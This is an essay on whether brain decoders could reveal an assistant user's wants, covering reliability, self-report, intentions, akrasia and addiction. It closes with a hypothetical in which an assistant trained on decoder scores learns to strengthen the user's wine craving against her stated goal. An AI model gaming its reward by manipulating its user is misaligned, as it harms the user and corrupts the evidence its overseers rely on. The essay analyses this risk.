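A decoder that worked for someone in January might not work in March. Researchers study this by scanning people twice and calculating an *intraclass correlation*. It is close to 1 if the differences between people stay the same from one scan to the next, and close to 0 if a person's first result barely helps predict how their second will compare with other people's. By convention, anything below 0.4 is poor. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites an analysis of 90 fMRI studies in which the average was 0.397.

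Responses to reward can be even less stable. In *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier stability estimates of 0.14 to 0.59 for reward tasks. Recent work on several large studies found stability below 0.10 for the nucleus accumbens, the structure whose activity predicted the popularity of crowdfunding projects.

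The researchers then scanned four people about twice a week, for 44 usable sessions in all. In one task, participants could win three dollars by pressing a button quickly. Consistency between sessions was again very low, and measurement noise didn't explain it. Participants' moods and alertness explained some of the variation, up to 31 per cent in one person.

A signal that varies with Dana's state could still be useful to an assistant that needs to know what she wants now. The assistant doesn't need to know whether she always responds more strongly than her neighbour. But this variation makes a single reading hard to interpret. A stronger response to a picture of wine on Friday than on Monday could mean that she wants wine more or that she slept better.

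Fine distinctions are also less reliable than coarse ones. In *Reliability of task‐evoked neural activation during face‐emotion paradigms*, 40 adults looked at pictures in up to three sessions over about two months. Their brain responses distinguished faces from other things more consistently than they distinguished angry faces from happy ones. An assistant would often need to make fine distinctions, such as whether Dana wants the Rioja or the Merlot.

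If a decoder is trained on other people, the patterns it learns may not hold for Dana. Chandler notes that training and using a decoder on one person avoids this problem, but that person then has to supply all the training data. T15's case suggests that this can be worth the effort. His brain activity when he tried to speak was still similar after 18 months, although the software kept adjusting to small changes. But he also kept giving the software sentences with known meanings, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for wants.

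### The best evidence about one person's feelings and preferences

Several experiments described earlier decoded reactions or preferences in individuals. Accuracy was mostly between 68 and 90 per cent for error responses, satisfaction with an image and choices between snacks. Each decoder had two possible answers and used brain activity recorded when the researchers knew what the person was reacting to.

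Implants can track feelings over longer periods. In 2018, Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and colleagues studied seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The participants rated their mood on a tablet several times over some days, and a decoder fitted to each person could predict changes in the ratings. In 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported similar results for chronic pain in four people, who rated their pain at home for months. These results are impressive because mood and pain are private states that an observer can't easily check. But they show only that a decoder can predict what people will say about how they feel, not that it is more accurate than their own reports.

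Decisions may be easier to find in brain signals than feelings. Scientific American describes a person who played blackjack with an implant in the parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. Some neurons responded to the value of each card, others responded to the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. Blackjack gives researchers a clear record of what the player decided and when. Shanechi warns in the same article that an implant's training data, which is hard to obtain, limits what it can decode.

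Decoding can require a lot of conversation. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* (Rainey, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a Japanese fMRI study of dreams in which each participant gave between 30 and 45 hours of interviews. The researchers needed these interviews to recognise a small number of objects, but journalists reported that they had recorded dreams.

### Can a decoder outrank the reports that trained it?

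The dream researchers needed interviews because they had no other way to learn what people had dreamed. Decoders of mood, pain and satisfaction depend on people's reports for the same reason. This suggests an argument against ever using these decoders to overrule anyone. If the only reason to believe that a signal means "wants wine" is that people who had it said they wanted wine, then someone who has the signal and says she doesn't want wine is a counterexample, and the decoder provides no independent evidence against what she says.

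A decoder trained on a person's reports can be more accurate than the reports themselves, because it learns from many of them at once. Suppose Dana rates how much she wants things from 0 to 10, and her ratings are typically off by 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings of the same want is typically off by only 2/√*n*, which is 0.2 points for 100 ratings. A decoder trained on hundreds of her ratings could therefore learn quite accurately which brain activity goes with which strength of want. If its readings were then typically off by 1 point, they would be more accurate than her individual ratings, even though it had learned everything from those ratings.

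Her rating would still be useful. If its errors were independent of the decoder's, the most accurate estimate would give the decoder four-fifths of the weight and her rating one-fifth, and would typically be off by about 0.9 points.

Thermometers gained their authority in a similar way. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings rose when things felt hotter. But after one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. People then sensibly believe the thermometer over their hands. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists used an imperfect standard to build a better one, which they could then use to correct the first.

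Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose Dana always overrates her wish to go to the gym by 3 points because she wants to be someone who enjoys it. The average of 100 ratings will still be 3 points too high, and a decoder trained on them will learn to reproduce the exaggeration. This is a problem for defenders of neural evidence, because flattering self-descriptions were one of the main faults they hoped it would correct.

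The researchers could avoid this problem if Dana's ratings were sometimes more honest. If she exaggerates only when her sporty sister is in the room, they could train the decoder on ratings she gives alone. If its output later conflicted with something she said in front of her sister, that output would be based on her more candid ratings, which would be reasonable grounds for asking her again in private. Someone would also have to decide which of her ratings are reliable, and Dana is the obvious person to ask.

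### What would count as an independent check

Scientists had reasons to trust thermometers beyond their agreement with touch. They could check them against fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water. In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Regnault compared thermometers of the same type under different conditions and rejected those that disagreed with one another. Later, a theory of heat explained what thermometers were measuring.

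The makers of a want decoder could imitate some of this. For fixed points, they might use cases that nobody doubts, such as a person who has not eaten all day and asks for dinner. Like Regnault, they could check whether two headsets give the same reading, and whether the reading stays the same when only Dana's tiredness or the picture on the screen changes.

The most informative test would take the cases where the decoder and Dana disagree and compare both with something not used in training, such as whether she drank the wine, gave it away, or would buy it again. A decoder that matches what she says 95 per cent of the time could still be wrong in nearly all of the other cases, which are the only ones where an override could arise. Its overall accuracy is therefore very little help in deciding whether to believe it over her.

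For some states, such a test is straightforward. Chandler gives the example of drowsiness, which a driver may fail to notice. If a decoder classifies him as drowsy and he says he isn't, researchers can check whether he reacts slowly or drifts out of his lane. People agree that slow reactions and drifting matter because the reason for asking about drowsiness is to find out whether he can drive.

It is much less clear what would show whether Dana wanted the wine. She might drink it out of habit, or leave it because a friend came round with beer. She might regret a bottle she wanted very much when she bought it. Somebody has to assume which outcomes reveal a want before any of them can confirm the decoder, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof showed for behaviour.

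There may be no single thing to measure. A "want" can be an urge, a plan, an expectation of pleasure or a judgement that something is worth having, and a person often has one without the others. Poldrack argued that reverse inference would remain weak until scientists had a much more detailed account of mental processes. Psychologists do not yet have such an account of wanting, as physicists eventually did of heat. It would therefore be safer for a company to sell a device that predicts regret, or how Dana will rate a bottle tomorrow, than to claim that its device can tell what she wants.

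How accurate a decoder needs to be also depends on what else is available. Chandler argues that we should judge new methods against existing ones rather than against a fixed standard. For a patient who can't communicate at all, even a modestly accurate decoder might be better than a relative's guess. Dana can talk, so a decoder has to do better than asking her. If Moran is right that people know what they intend by making up their minds, a decoder would not be a better authority than Dana on her decisions, however well it measured her urges.

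### What a thought is about

Some philosophers doubt that a brain recording alone could reveal a want, however good the equipment. They hold that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head, a view called *externalism*. In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, Rainey (2025) uses this view to argue that brain data can help predict mental states but can't be read like words on a page.

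The American philosopher Hilary Putnam supported externalism with a thought experiment. In Rainey's version, a distant planet is just like Earth, except that the metal people there call "gold" has a different chemical structure. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could have identical brain activity when each thinks "I want a gold ring". But they want different metals, and no brain scan could show which metal each woman wants.

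Rainey and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Steven Rose on an imaginary "cerebroscope" that records every neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Rose argues that even this device couldn't show that someone was seeing a red bus unless it had been recording that person since birth or earlier. The meaning of a pattern of brain activity depends on how that particular brain developed, which a recording of the present moment leaves out.

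The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if they rely on it as others rely on their brains. Suppose Dana writes down the wines she likes and no longer tries to remember them. When she wants "the one from the list", her brain may contain nothing that distinguishes that wine from any other, so an assistant would learn more from the list than from her brain signals.

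Externalism is a fairly weak practical objection to brain decoders, because the assistant knows which planet Dana lives on and can read her shopping list. It would always combine a brain signal with information about her surroundings, as the UCLA copilot combined EEG with a camera. Rainey himself claims only to raise enough doubt to show that the brain alone is not sufficient. But the argument does explain why a signal labelled "want" is much less useful than a sentence, which usually specifies what the person wants. With only the signal, the assistant has to guess this from the context and may guess wrongly.

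Externalism also raises the worry that Dana could be wrong about her own thoughts without being able to tell, since the outside world helps to fix what they are. Davidson replied that the same surroundings fix both what she wants and what she means when she says so. When the woman on Earth says "I want gold", her word and her want both refer to the metal on Earth. An observer who has only a recording has no such guarantee that his description of her want will match it.

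### Intentions before awareness

A decoder might have an advantage over speech if it could detect an intention before the person was aware of it. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in 1983. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face and moved a hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. On average they placed the wish about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a slow build-up in their EEG, the *readiness potential*, had begun about 550 milliseconds before the movement.

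Many people concluded that the brain makes a decision before the person is aware of it. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues seemed to find a much longer delay. Their participants lay in an fMRI scanner and pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they liked. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex predicted which hand they would use up to about seven seconds before they felt they had decided.

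The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An assistant that acted on them would press the wrong button about four times in ten. In a later reanalysis, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska predicted the presses about as well from each participant's previous presses alone. The early brain activity might therefore reflect a leaning towards one hand, left over from earlier choices, rather than a decision already made.

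In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested another explanation of Libet's result that also undermines the usual reading. They proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people with no reason to move at any particular moment tend to move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then show a steady rise beforehand. On this account, the rise is mostly random drift, and the decision comes near its end. If they are right, a decoder that detects the early part of the rise is detecting that movement has become more likely, before the person has formed a settled intention.

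Libet thought people could still veto a movement after becoming aware of the wish to make it. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and colleagues tested how late a veto is possible. Participants played a game against a computer that monitored their EEG for readiness potentials. They won points by pressing a pedal while a light was green. The computer tried to predict each press and turn the light red first, which was the signal to stop.

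Participants could often cancel a movement during most of the build-up of the readiness potential. They lost this ability about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If the light changed later than that, they began to move anyway, but could sometimes stop before the pedal was fully down.

According to Scientific American, the pianist Nancy Smith had electrodes in her posterior parietal cortex as well as her motor cortex, and her implant detected her intention to play before she consciously attempted to. She had agreed to play a tune and was imagining the keys, so the early signal mainly determined when the next note sounded. She was still the one playing the tune, even though the implant sounded the notes a little early.

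Synchron's error signal also comes before the user notices the mistake. The company has not reported how often the signal is wrong. Most selections are presumably intended, so even a low false-alarm rate could interrupt many of them.

### Is an intention a decision while a person can still cancel it?

A decision still counts as a decision while it can be reversed. If Dana decides on Monday to go to the gym on Thursday, she can cancel at any time until then, but the assistant is right to book the class. People make plans partly so that they and others can act on them in advance.

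Monday's plan is a decision because she has settled the question, at least for now. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that the early activity in Libet's experiments could reflect an urge, or preparation for a later decision, rather than a decision. Libet had also asked some participants to get ready to move at a set time and then not do so. Their EEG also showed a build-up, although they never intended to move, so preparation can occur without a decision to act.

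The pedal game shows why an assistant should care about the difference. Participants intended to press the pedal *unless the light turned red*. A machine that pressed it for them as soon as it detected a readiness potential would have saved them a fraction of a second. But it would also have made them lose points whenever the light then turned red, because they would have had no time to respond to the change.

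Whether that time is worth giving up depends on the task. Someone with a robotic arm may want it to start preparing as soon as their brain does, because a delay makes the arm feel clumsy. The arm could ready its motors or turn towards a cup, but wait for the conscious command before closing its grip. The rule Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed for early signals would allow this.

An error signal can instead give people more time if the software holds a doubtful selection rather than correcting it immediately. If the software corrected it immediately, a user who really wanted the unusual option would have to undo the correction.

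An assistant that ordered Dana's wine when it detected her getting ready to speak would save her almost no time, because she takes only a second or two to ask for a bottle and the delivery takes much longer. It would also buy wine on the evenings when she was about to ask but decided against it.

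## What akrasia and addiction show about each source

Both sides of the argument about brain signals use the example of people who act against their own judgement. When a smoker lights a cigarette just after saying that she shouldn't, people who distrust words can point out that hers didn't predict what she did, and people who distrust choices can reply that she values the cigarette less than her behaviour suggests. Such cases don't all favour the same source, so we have to ask each time which source best reflects what the person values.

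### Two kinds of weakness

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Plato's Socrates thought this was impossible, because nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*.

Davidson disagreed in a 1970 essay. On his definition, a person acts akratically when she does something intentionally while believing that she could do something else that would be better, all things considered. His best-known example shows that habit and a sense of duty, as well as appetite, can lead a person to act against their judgement. A man who has just settled into bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that it would be better to stay where he is, because his teeth are strong and getting up would spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes them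 anyway.

Davidson thought the man judges that staying in bed is better in light of all his reasons, but also judges outright that brushing his teeth is better, and acts on the second judgement. The two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is relative to a set of reasons, but holding both is irrational. Many philosophers reject this account, as Sergio Tenenbaum notes, and some think people can act even against their outright judgement.

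Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "I really shouldn't, but order me a bottle of wine." Her judgement that she shouldn't is probably better evidence of what she values than her request is, but only the request is an instruction. She has already told the assistant about her doubts, so a brain decoder that detected them would add nothing.

The British philosopher Richard Holton described a different weakness, which is harder to notice. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes his claim that in the central cases people "fail to act on their intentions". A person is weak-willed in Holton's sense only if she revises an intention when she shouldn't. *What in the world is weakness of will?* accepts that this differs from akrasia but says he was rash to claim that it alone matches the ordinary idea of weakness. Stroud and Svirsky (2019) report in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Holton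 later became less sure.

Holton's distinction matters because he thinks temptation normally changes what people judge to be best. At nine in the evening, Dana may sincerely believe that tonight is a reasonable exception to her resolution not to drink. If she then drinks, she is doing what she now thinks best, so she isn't akratic. If the assistant asks whether she is sure, she will truthfully say yes. The evidence of weakness of will is her earlier resolution and the lack of any new reason to drop it, and a craving reading doesn't measure either.

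Keeping a resolution isn't always better, either. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, points out that a person can be strong-willed in acting against her best judgement. A runner might resolve to finish a marathon and keep going on an injured knee, even though she now thinks she should stop.

### Why preferences reverse as a reward gets closer

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie explained many of these reversals by the way people and other animals value delayed rewards. The value of a reward drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. A common formula for it is

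*V* = *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is what the reward is worth when it arrives, *D* is the delay, *k* is a measure of impatience and *V* is what the reward is worth now.

Suppose a glass of wine is worth 40 to Dana when she drinks it, a clear head 12 hours later is worth 100, and *k* is 0.2 per hour:

| Time until the wine | Present value of the wine | Present value of the clear head | What she prefers |
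|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6.9 | 12.2 | Clear head |
| 3 hours | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| None | 40 | 29.4 | Wine |

She switches three hours before the wine, although she has learned nothing new and neither reward has changed. If both rewards instead lost 5 per cent of their value per hour of delay, the clear head would always be worth about 35 per cent more than the wine, and she would never switch.

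In this example, Dana's words and choices agree at any given time. The day before, she asks for no wine and would pick none, and in the evening she asks for wine and picks it. So a rule that ranks words above choices, or the reverse, wouldn't settle the conflict. The assistant would need a reason to prefer one time to another. Ainslie's experiments with pigeons suggest a reason, because some of the birds learned to peck a key whose only effect was to keep a tempting option from appearing later. People do something similar when they commit themselves in advance.

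A brain scan can separate two influences on a choice without showing which of them is the bias. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between earlier and later payments. Some areas associated with emotion and reward were more active when one payment was immediate, while other areas responded to every choice. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this division in 2007 after finding that activity in reward areas tracked how much people valued a payment, whatever its delay. Even if McClure's team was right, somebody would still have to decide whether one system exaggerates the appeal of the present or the other exaggerates the importance of the future.

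### "Wanting" without liking

Addiction provides the best evidence that a strong neural signal can differ from what a person values. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1993 that the brain has partly separate systems for being drawn to a reward and for enjoying it. The first relies on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In some people, repeated drug use makes this system lastingly oversensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains that these people increasingly "want" the drug without liking it any more.

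The theory rests on experiments with animals. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can score the reactions without making the rat work for food. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ordinary rats when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that left them with extra dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

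In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to turn away from it. The researchers then used drugs to induce salt hunger. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had never enjoyed the salt, so their "wanting" could not have come from a memory of liking it.

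Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of a rat's pleasure, but people can report what they feel. In a 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues, men with a history of heroin addiction kept pressing a lever for injections of morphine so weak that they couldn't tell them from a placebo. Their choices showed that something drew them to the drug, but their reports gave no sign that they enjoyed it.

*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting", in quotation marks, doesn't need a conscious goal and can be unpleasant. According to *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind*, the theory implies that an addicted person's brain gives drug cues the highest priority whether or not the person endorses it. So a decoder that correctly detected "wanting" would not have detected what people usually mean when they say they want something.

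*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's description of the "wanting" systems as large and robust and the liking systems as smaller and fragile. Both lie deep in the brain, where a scalp headset picks up little, but scanners and implants can measure their activity. These devices may detect "wanting" more easily because its systems are larger, yet that may be the signal the user most wants the assistant to ignore.

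Other theories of addiction imply different limits on a decoder. If drinking has become a habit, Dana might order wine on a Friday without any craving, and a low reading wouldn't show that she had thought about the order. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls Robinson and Berridge's theory useful but incomplete, because it explains little about the processes that normally restrain motivation and sometimes fail. A decoder of "wanting" wouldn't show how well those processes were working.

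### A brain signature of craving

The best-known attempt to decode craving is a 2023 fMRI study by Leonie Koban, Tor Wager and Hedy Kober. They analysed scans of 99 people who looked at pictures of drugs and food and rated their cravings. They found a pattern of activity across many brain areas that predicted the ratings, and named it the *Neurobiological Craving Signature*. By comparing each person's response to drug pictures with their response to food pictures, they could tell drug users from non-users with 82 per cent accuracy.

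That figure is about who uses drugs, not whether someone has a craving at a given moment. PsyPost's *Scientists identify pattern of brain activation that differentiates drug users from non-users* (2023) also notes that the researchers used a limited set of very tempting pictures and did not test the same people in conditions without craving. The signature might therefore partly reflect other strong reactions.

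A decoder trained on ratings needs an independent check, and *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes*, a 2026 study of people with alcohol use disorder, provides one. The signature worked with a different picture task, distinguished more severe cases from milder ones, and predicted patients' later outcomes. But a patient at high risk of relapse may be the one who most wants to stop drinking. An assistant that took her scan as evidence of her goal would wrongly conclude that she wants to drink.

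The signature doesn't always match what people say about their cravings. *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients* describes hospital patients withdrawing from alcohol who ate either a ketogenic diet (very low in carbohydrates) or a standard one for three weeks. The ketogenic group had lower signature scores and gave lower ratings of how much they wanted the drinks in the pictures. But across individuals, the scores didn't correlate with ratings of either craving or wanting. The study was small and may have missed a weak relationship, but it gives little support for using one patient's score to correct what that patient says about a craving.

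### Willing and unwilling addicts

Even a decoder that detected cravings perfectly would not show what the person thinks of them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about desires, which he called *second-order*. A person who wants a drug has a first-order desire, and if she also wants to be rid of that desire, she has a second-order one.

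Frankfurt's *unwilling addict* wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and she wants the desire to refrain to determine what she does. The *willing addict* has the same craving but is happy with it, and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt also described a *wanton*, who has no view about which desire should determine what they do.

All three could have the same brain activity when they see the drug, and all three might buy it. Neither the craving nor the purchase would then distinguish them, but a sincere answer to "Do you want to be someone who acts on this?" could. A decoder might one day detect whether a person endorses a craving, but its makers would have to train it on people who had said whether they did.

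A second-order desire can also mislead. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is only another desire, and asked why it should have any special claim to represent the person. A disapproving relative might make Dana so ashamed of enjoying wine that she wishes she didn't, even though the pleasure is harmless. Frankfurt later replied that a desire represents a person when she identifies with it wholeheartedly, without further doubt. This makes her standing attitude better evidence than a passing wish, but it doesn't guarantee that the attitude is wise or free of pressure.

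### Using brain evidence to discount some choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, use neuroscience to identify choices that economists should set aside when they work out what is good for a person, rather than to read what that person wants.

In their model, an addicted person makes decisions in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode, she considers all her options and their consequences. Cues such as the sight of a bar can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the substance whatever her preferences are. Past use makes the switch more likely. In the cold mode, she knows this and plans around it.

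Suppose a party is worth 10 to her, but she has a 40 per cent chance of entering the hot mode there and relapsing, which would leave her 30 worse off. The expected value of going is 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −2, so she stays at home. An observer who knew nothing about her addiction would conclude that she dislikes parties. If she went and drank, he would conclude that she prefers drinking. The model implies that both conclusions would be wrong.

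Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that addictive substances disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. A choice made when those cues are present then rests on badly processed information, like a choice between written options in a room too dark to read them. They recommend relying on choices made in other conditions, such as advance commitments.

An assistant could apply this by giving less weight to requests that Dana makes in the hot mode. It would still have to learn her goal from what she said and chose in the cold mode, because the brain evidence only identifies choices to discount and doesn't show what she prefers instead. The model also simplifies real cravings. It assumes that a person in the hot mode would drink regardless of her preferences, so her request would carry no information about them. In reality, someone with a craving may also have decided calmly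 that she wants wine with dinner.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to a broader programme in economics that includes this work. The programme's supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Nobody has explained how that agent would reason, or why its preferences would be consistent.

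They illustrate the problem with an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, whatever time the snack would arrive. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar rather than an apple the following week, but that doesn't show which choice is the mistake.

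Better reasoning might not give a person a settled preference. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front. They then suppose he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If his reasons don't settle whether cake is better than fruit, he can still take whichever is at the front without making an error, and he would have no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

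Defenders of the programme reply that they can correct errors without believing in an inner agent, and in some cases they clearly can. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake. They also allow that a two-mode model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Such a person has said which mode she endorses. If Dana merely orders more wine on Friday nights than on Monday mornings, there is no comparable evidence that her Monday choices are the right ones.

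### Implants that respond to craving

A few people already have implants that act on craving-like signals. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) describes two women, aged 45 and 56, with binge eating disorder and severe obesity, who had regained most or all of the weight they lost after stomach surgery. Each received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the reward structure whose activity forecast the popularity of crowdfunding projects. *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes the trial's design, which allowed for six participants.

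For the first six months the device only recorded. The women kept food diaries and swiped a magnet to mark cravings that came before they lost control. Slow electrical activity in the nucleus accumbens was stronger at those moments than when they were merely hungry. In the laboratory, the women were offered a buffet of their favourite foods, and when they lost control, this activity also rose in the two seconds before each bite. It did not rise before bites of a standard meal.

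The team then programmed the device to deliver a brief burst of stimulation whenever it detected this activity. After six months, episodes of uncontrolled eating had fallen by 80 per cent in one woman and 87 per cent in the other, who no longer met the criteria for the disorder. The women had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kg, and both said they felt more in control. *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity* describes a participant whose weekly episodes fell from 12 to five over 12 weeks of similar stimulation.

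These are promising results from very few people, and they depend largely on what the participants reported. Shivacharan and colleagues kept the two women from knowing when stimulation was on, but had no separate control group. The signal also sometimes appeared when neither woman was losing control, and it is normal during sleep, so the researchers limited stimulation to between 7am and 10pm.

In 2025, a team led by Casey Halpern, who also worked on the earlier trial, described a participant who had the same type of implant and was taking the weight-loss drug tirzepatide. At first she had little preoccupation with food and little of the slow activity. Both returned some months later, although she was still taking the drug. This makes it more plausible that the signal tracks the urge, but the evidence comes from one person.

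The women's own goals determined how the treatment used the signal. They had tried diets, exercise, medication and surgery before they volunteered for brain implants, and the researchers found the signal using cravings the women had marked. The device then acted against those cravings, whereas a shopping assistant that treated the same brain activity as a request would have ordered the food.

### Does addiction take away control?

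How much a craving should count against a request depends partly on whether an addicted person can resist the craving. Some researchers describe addiction as a brain disease that makes drug use compulsive. Others, such as the psychologist Gene Heyman, think drug use remains a choice, though a bad one, and that addicted people respond to incentives as other people do.

Several findings support Heyman. In a study published in 2000, Carl Hart and colleagues let crack cocaine users on a hospital ward choose between a dose of the drug and five dollars. The users usually took a large dose but often chose the money over a small one. Lee Robins followed US soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or other opioids in Vietnam and found that only about 12 per cent became addicted again in their first three years at home. Both results are hard to explain if no addicted person can refuse a drug.

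But a person can lack control without facing an irresistible desire. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* argues that addictive behaviour is compulsive because people make systematic errors in decisions about drugs, driven by processes that don't depend on their judgement or on what they like. It suggests incentive sensitization as one mechanism. On this view, Hart's participants could turn down a single dose and still, over months, keep using a drug they had decided to give up.

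A craving reading might show how strongly something attracts Dana, but it doesn't settle the dispute in her case, because people sometimes resist strong cravings and give in to weak ones. If addiction mainly makes refusing harder, her request is still a decision, made under pressure, and she may welcome an assistant that makes drinking a little less convenient. If addiction sometimes removes control, there is a better case for treating particular requests as nonvoluntary in Feinberg's sense. To treat a request that way, the assistant would need evidence of lost control, such as repeated failed attempts to stop, and not just of craving.

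### When the judgement is what errs

In all these addiction cases, the person's considered words look more trustworthy than her urges. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that urges can sometimes be the more trustworthy of the two. *Weakness of Will and Responsibility for Action* (Perring, 2008) mentions her arguments that weakness of will can be rational.

Her best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping someone escape is a kind of theft, so he sets off to report Jim. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

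Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to act even though he doesn't recognise it as a reason. His behaviour reflects what he cares about better than his stated judgement does. A brain decoder might have supported either the behaviour or the judgement, depending on whether it detected his sympathy or his guilt.

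An assistant could still have served Huck well by doing what he told it. He was wrong about what he ought to do, but when the moment came he spoke up for Jim. The example therefore counts against an assistant that enforces people's professed principles, but not against one that follows their current instructions. We also find it easy to agree with Arpaly because we know that slavery was wrong. If Huck had believed in freeing Jim and then betrayed him out of prejudice, he would also have acted against his judgement, and few people would want an assistant to trust the action.

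In a non-moral example from Arpaly, Emily has always believed she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but once she starts, she feels restless and unhappy. She feels this way because the programme is wrong for her, given her talents and what she cares about. She leaves, still thinking she ought to stay. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than staying would have been.

Dana's dread of the gym could be like Emily's restlessness, or it could be an aversion that keeps her from something she values. A decoder that labels both "dread" can't distinguish them, but how the signal changes might help. Emily's unhappiness would probably lift if she moved to work that suited her. A craving can persist when the reward no longer gives pleasure, as it did for the men who worked for morphine they couldn't feel. So when the assistant offers Dana alternatives to her usual class, it could check whether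 the dread lifts. If it does, the assistant could tell her and let her decide whether that is a reason to switch.

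## Assistants that change the brain signals they are meant to follow

If Dana's assistant offers her a swim instead of her usual class and her dread lifts, it may have found exercise that suits her. It could also get rid of the dread by never mentioning exercise again. The decoder would show less dread either way. The assistant and decoder form a *closed loop*, in which a device reads brain activity, acts on it, and so changes the activity it reads next.

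A closed loop is riskier when the assistant learns from the results. Suppose its makers train it to raise a decoder's estimate of how much Dana wants what it shows her. It can do this by serving her goals or by changing her so that she wants what it shows. The estimate rises in both cases, so no one can tell from the estimate alone which happened.

Suppose Dana has told the assistant she wants to drink less. It makes one suggestion every evening, and the decoder scores her response from 0 to 1. Suggestions that help with her goal, such as alcohol-free drinks, always score 0.6. Pictures of wine score 0.5 on the first evening, but they strengthen her craving, so they score 0.9 after that.

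| Evenings counted | Total for serving her goal | Total for showing wine | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Her goal |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Wine |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | Wine |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 | Wine |

An assistant that maximised its total score over ten evenings would show Dana the wine. One that looked only one evening ahead would serve her goal, but looking two evenings ahead is enough to make it show her the wine instead. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever behaviour leads to higher scores, and here that behaviour makes her crave wine.

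The reading would also become nearly useless as evidence of what she would have wanted without the pictures. Suppose the decoder originally gave a high reading on 80 per cent of evenings when she wanted wine and on 20 per cent of evenings when she didn't. If both kinds of evening were equally common, there was an 80 per cent chance that she wanted wine when the reading was high. If the pictures raise those rates to 95 and 90 per cent, a high reading means only a 51 per cent chance that she would have wanted wine without them. The decoder may still be measuring her craving correctly. But if the assistant were allowed to override her whenever the reading was high, it could use the pictures to produce a high reading.

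### Rewards that an assistant can influence

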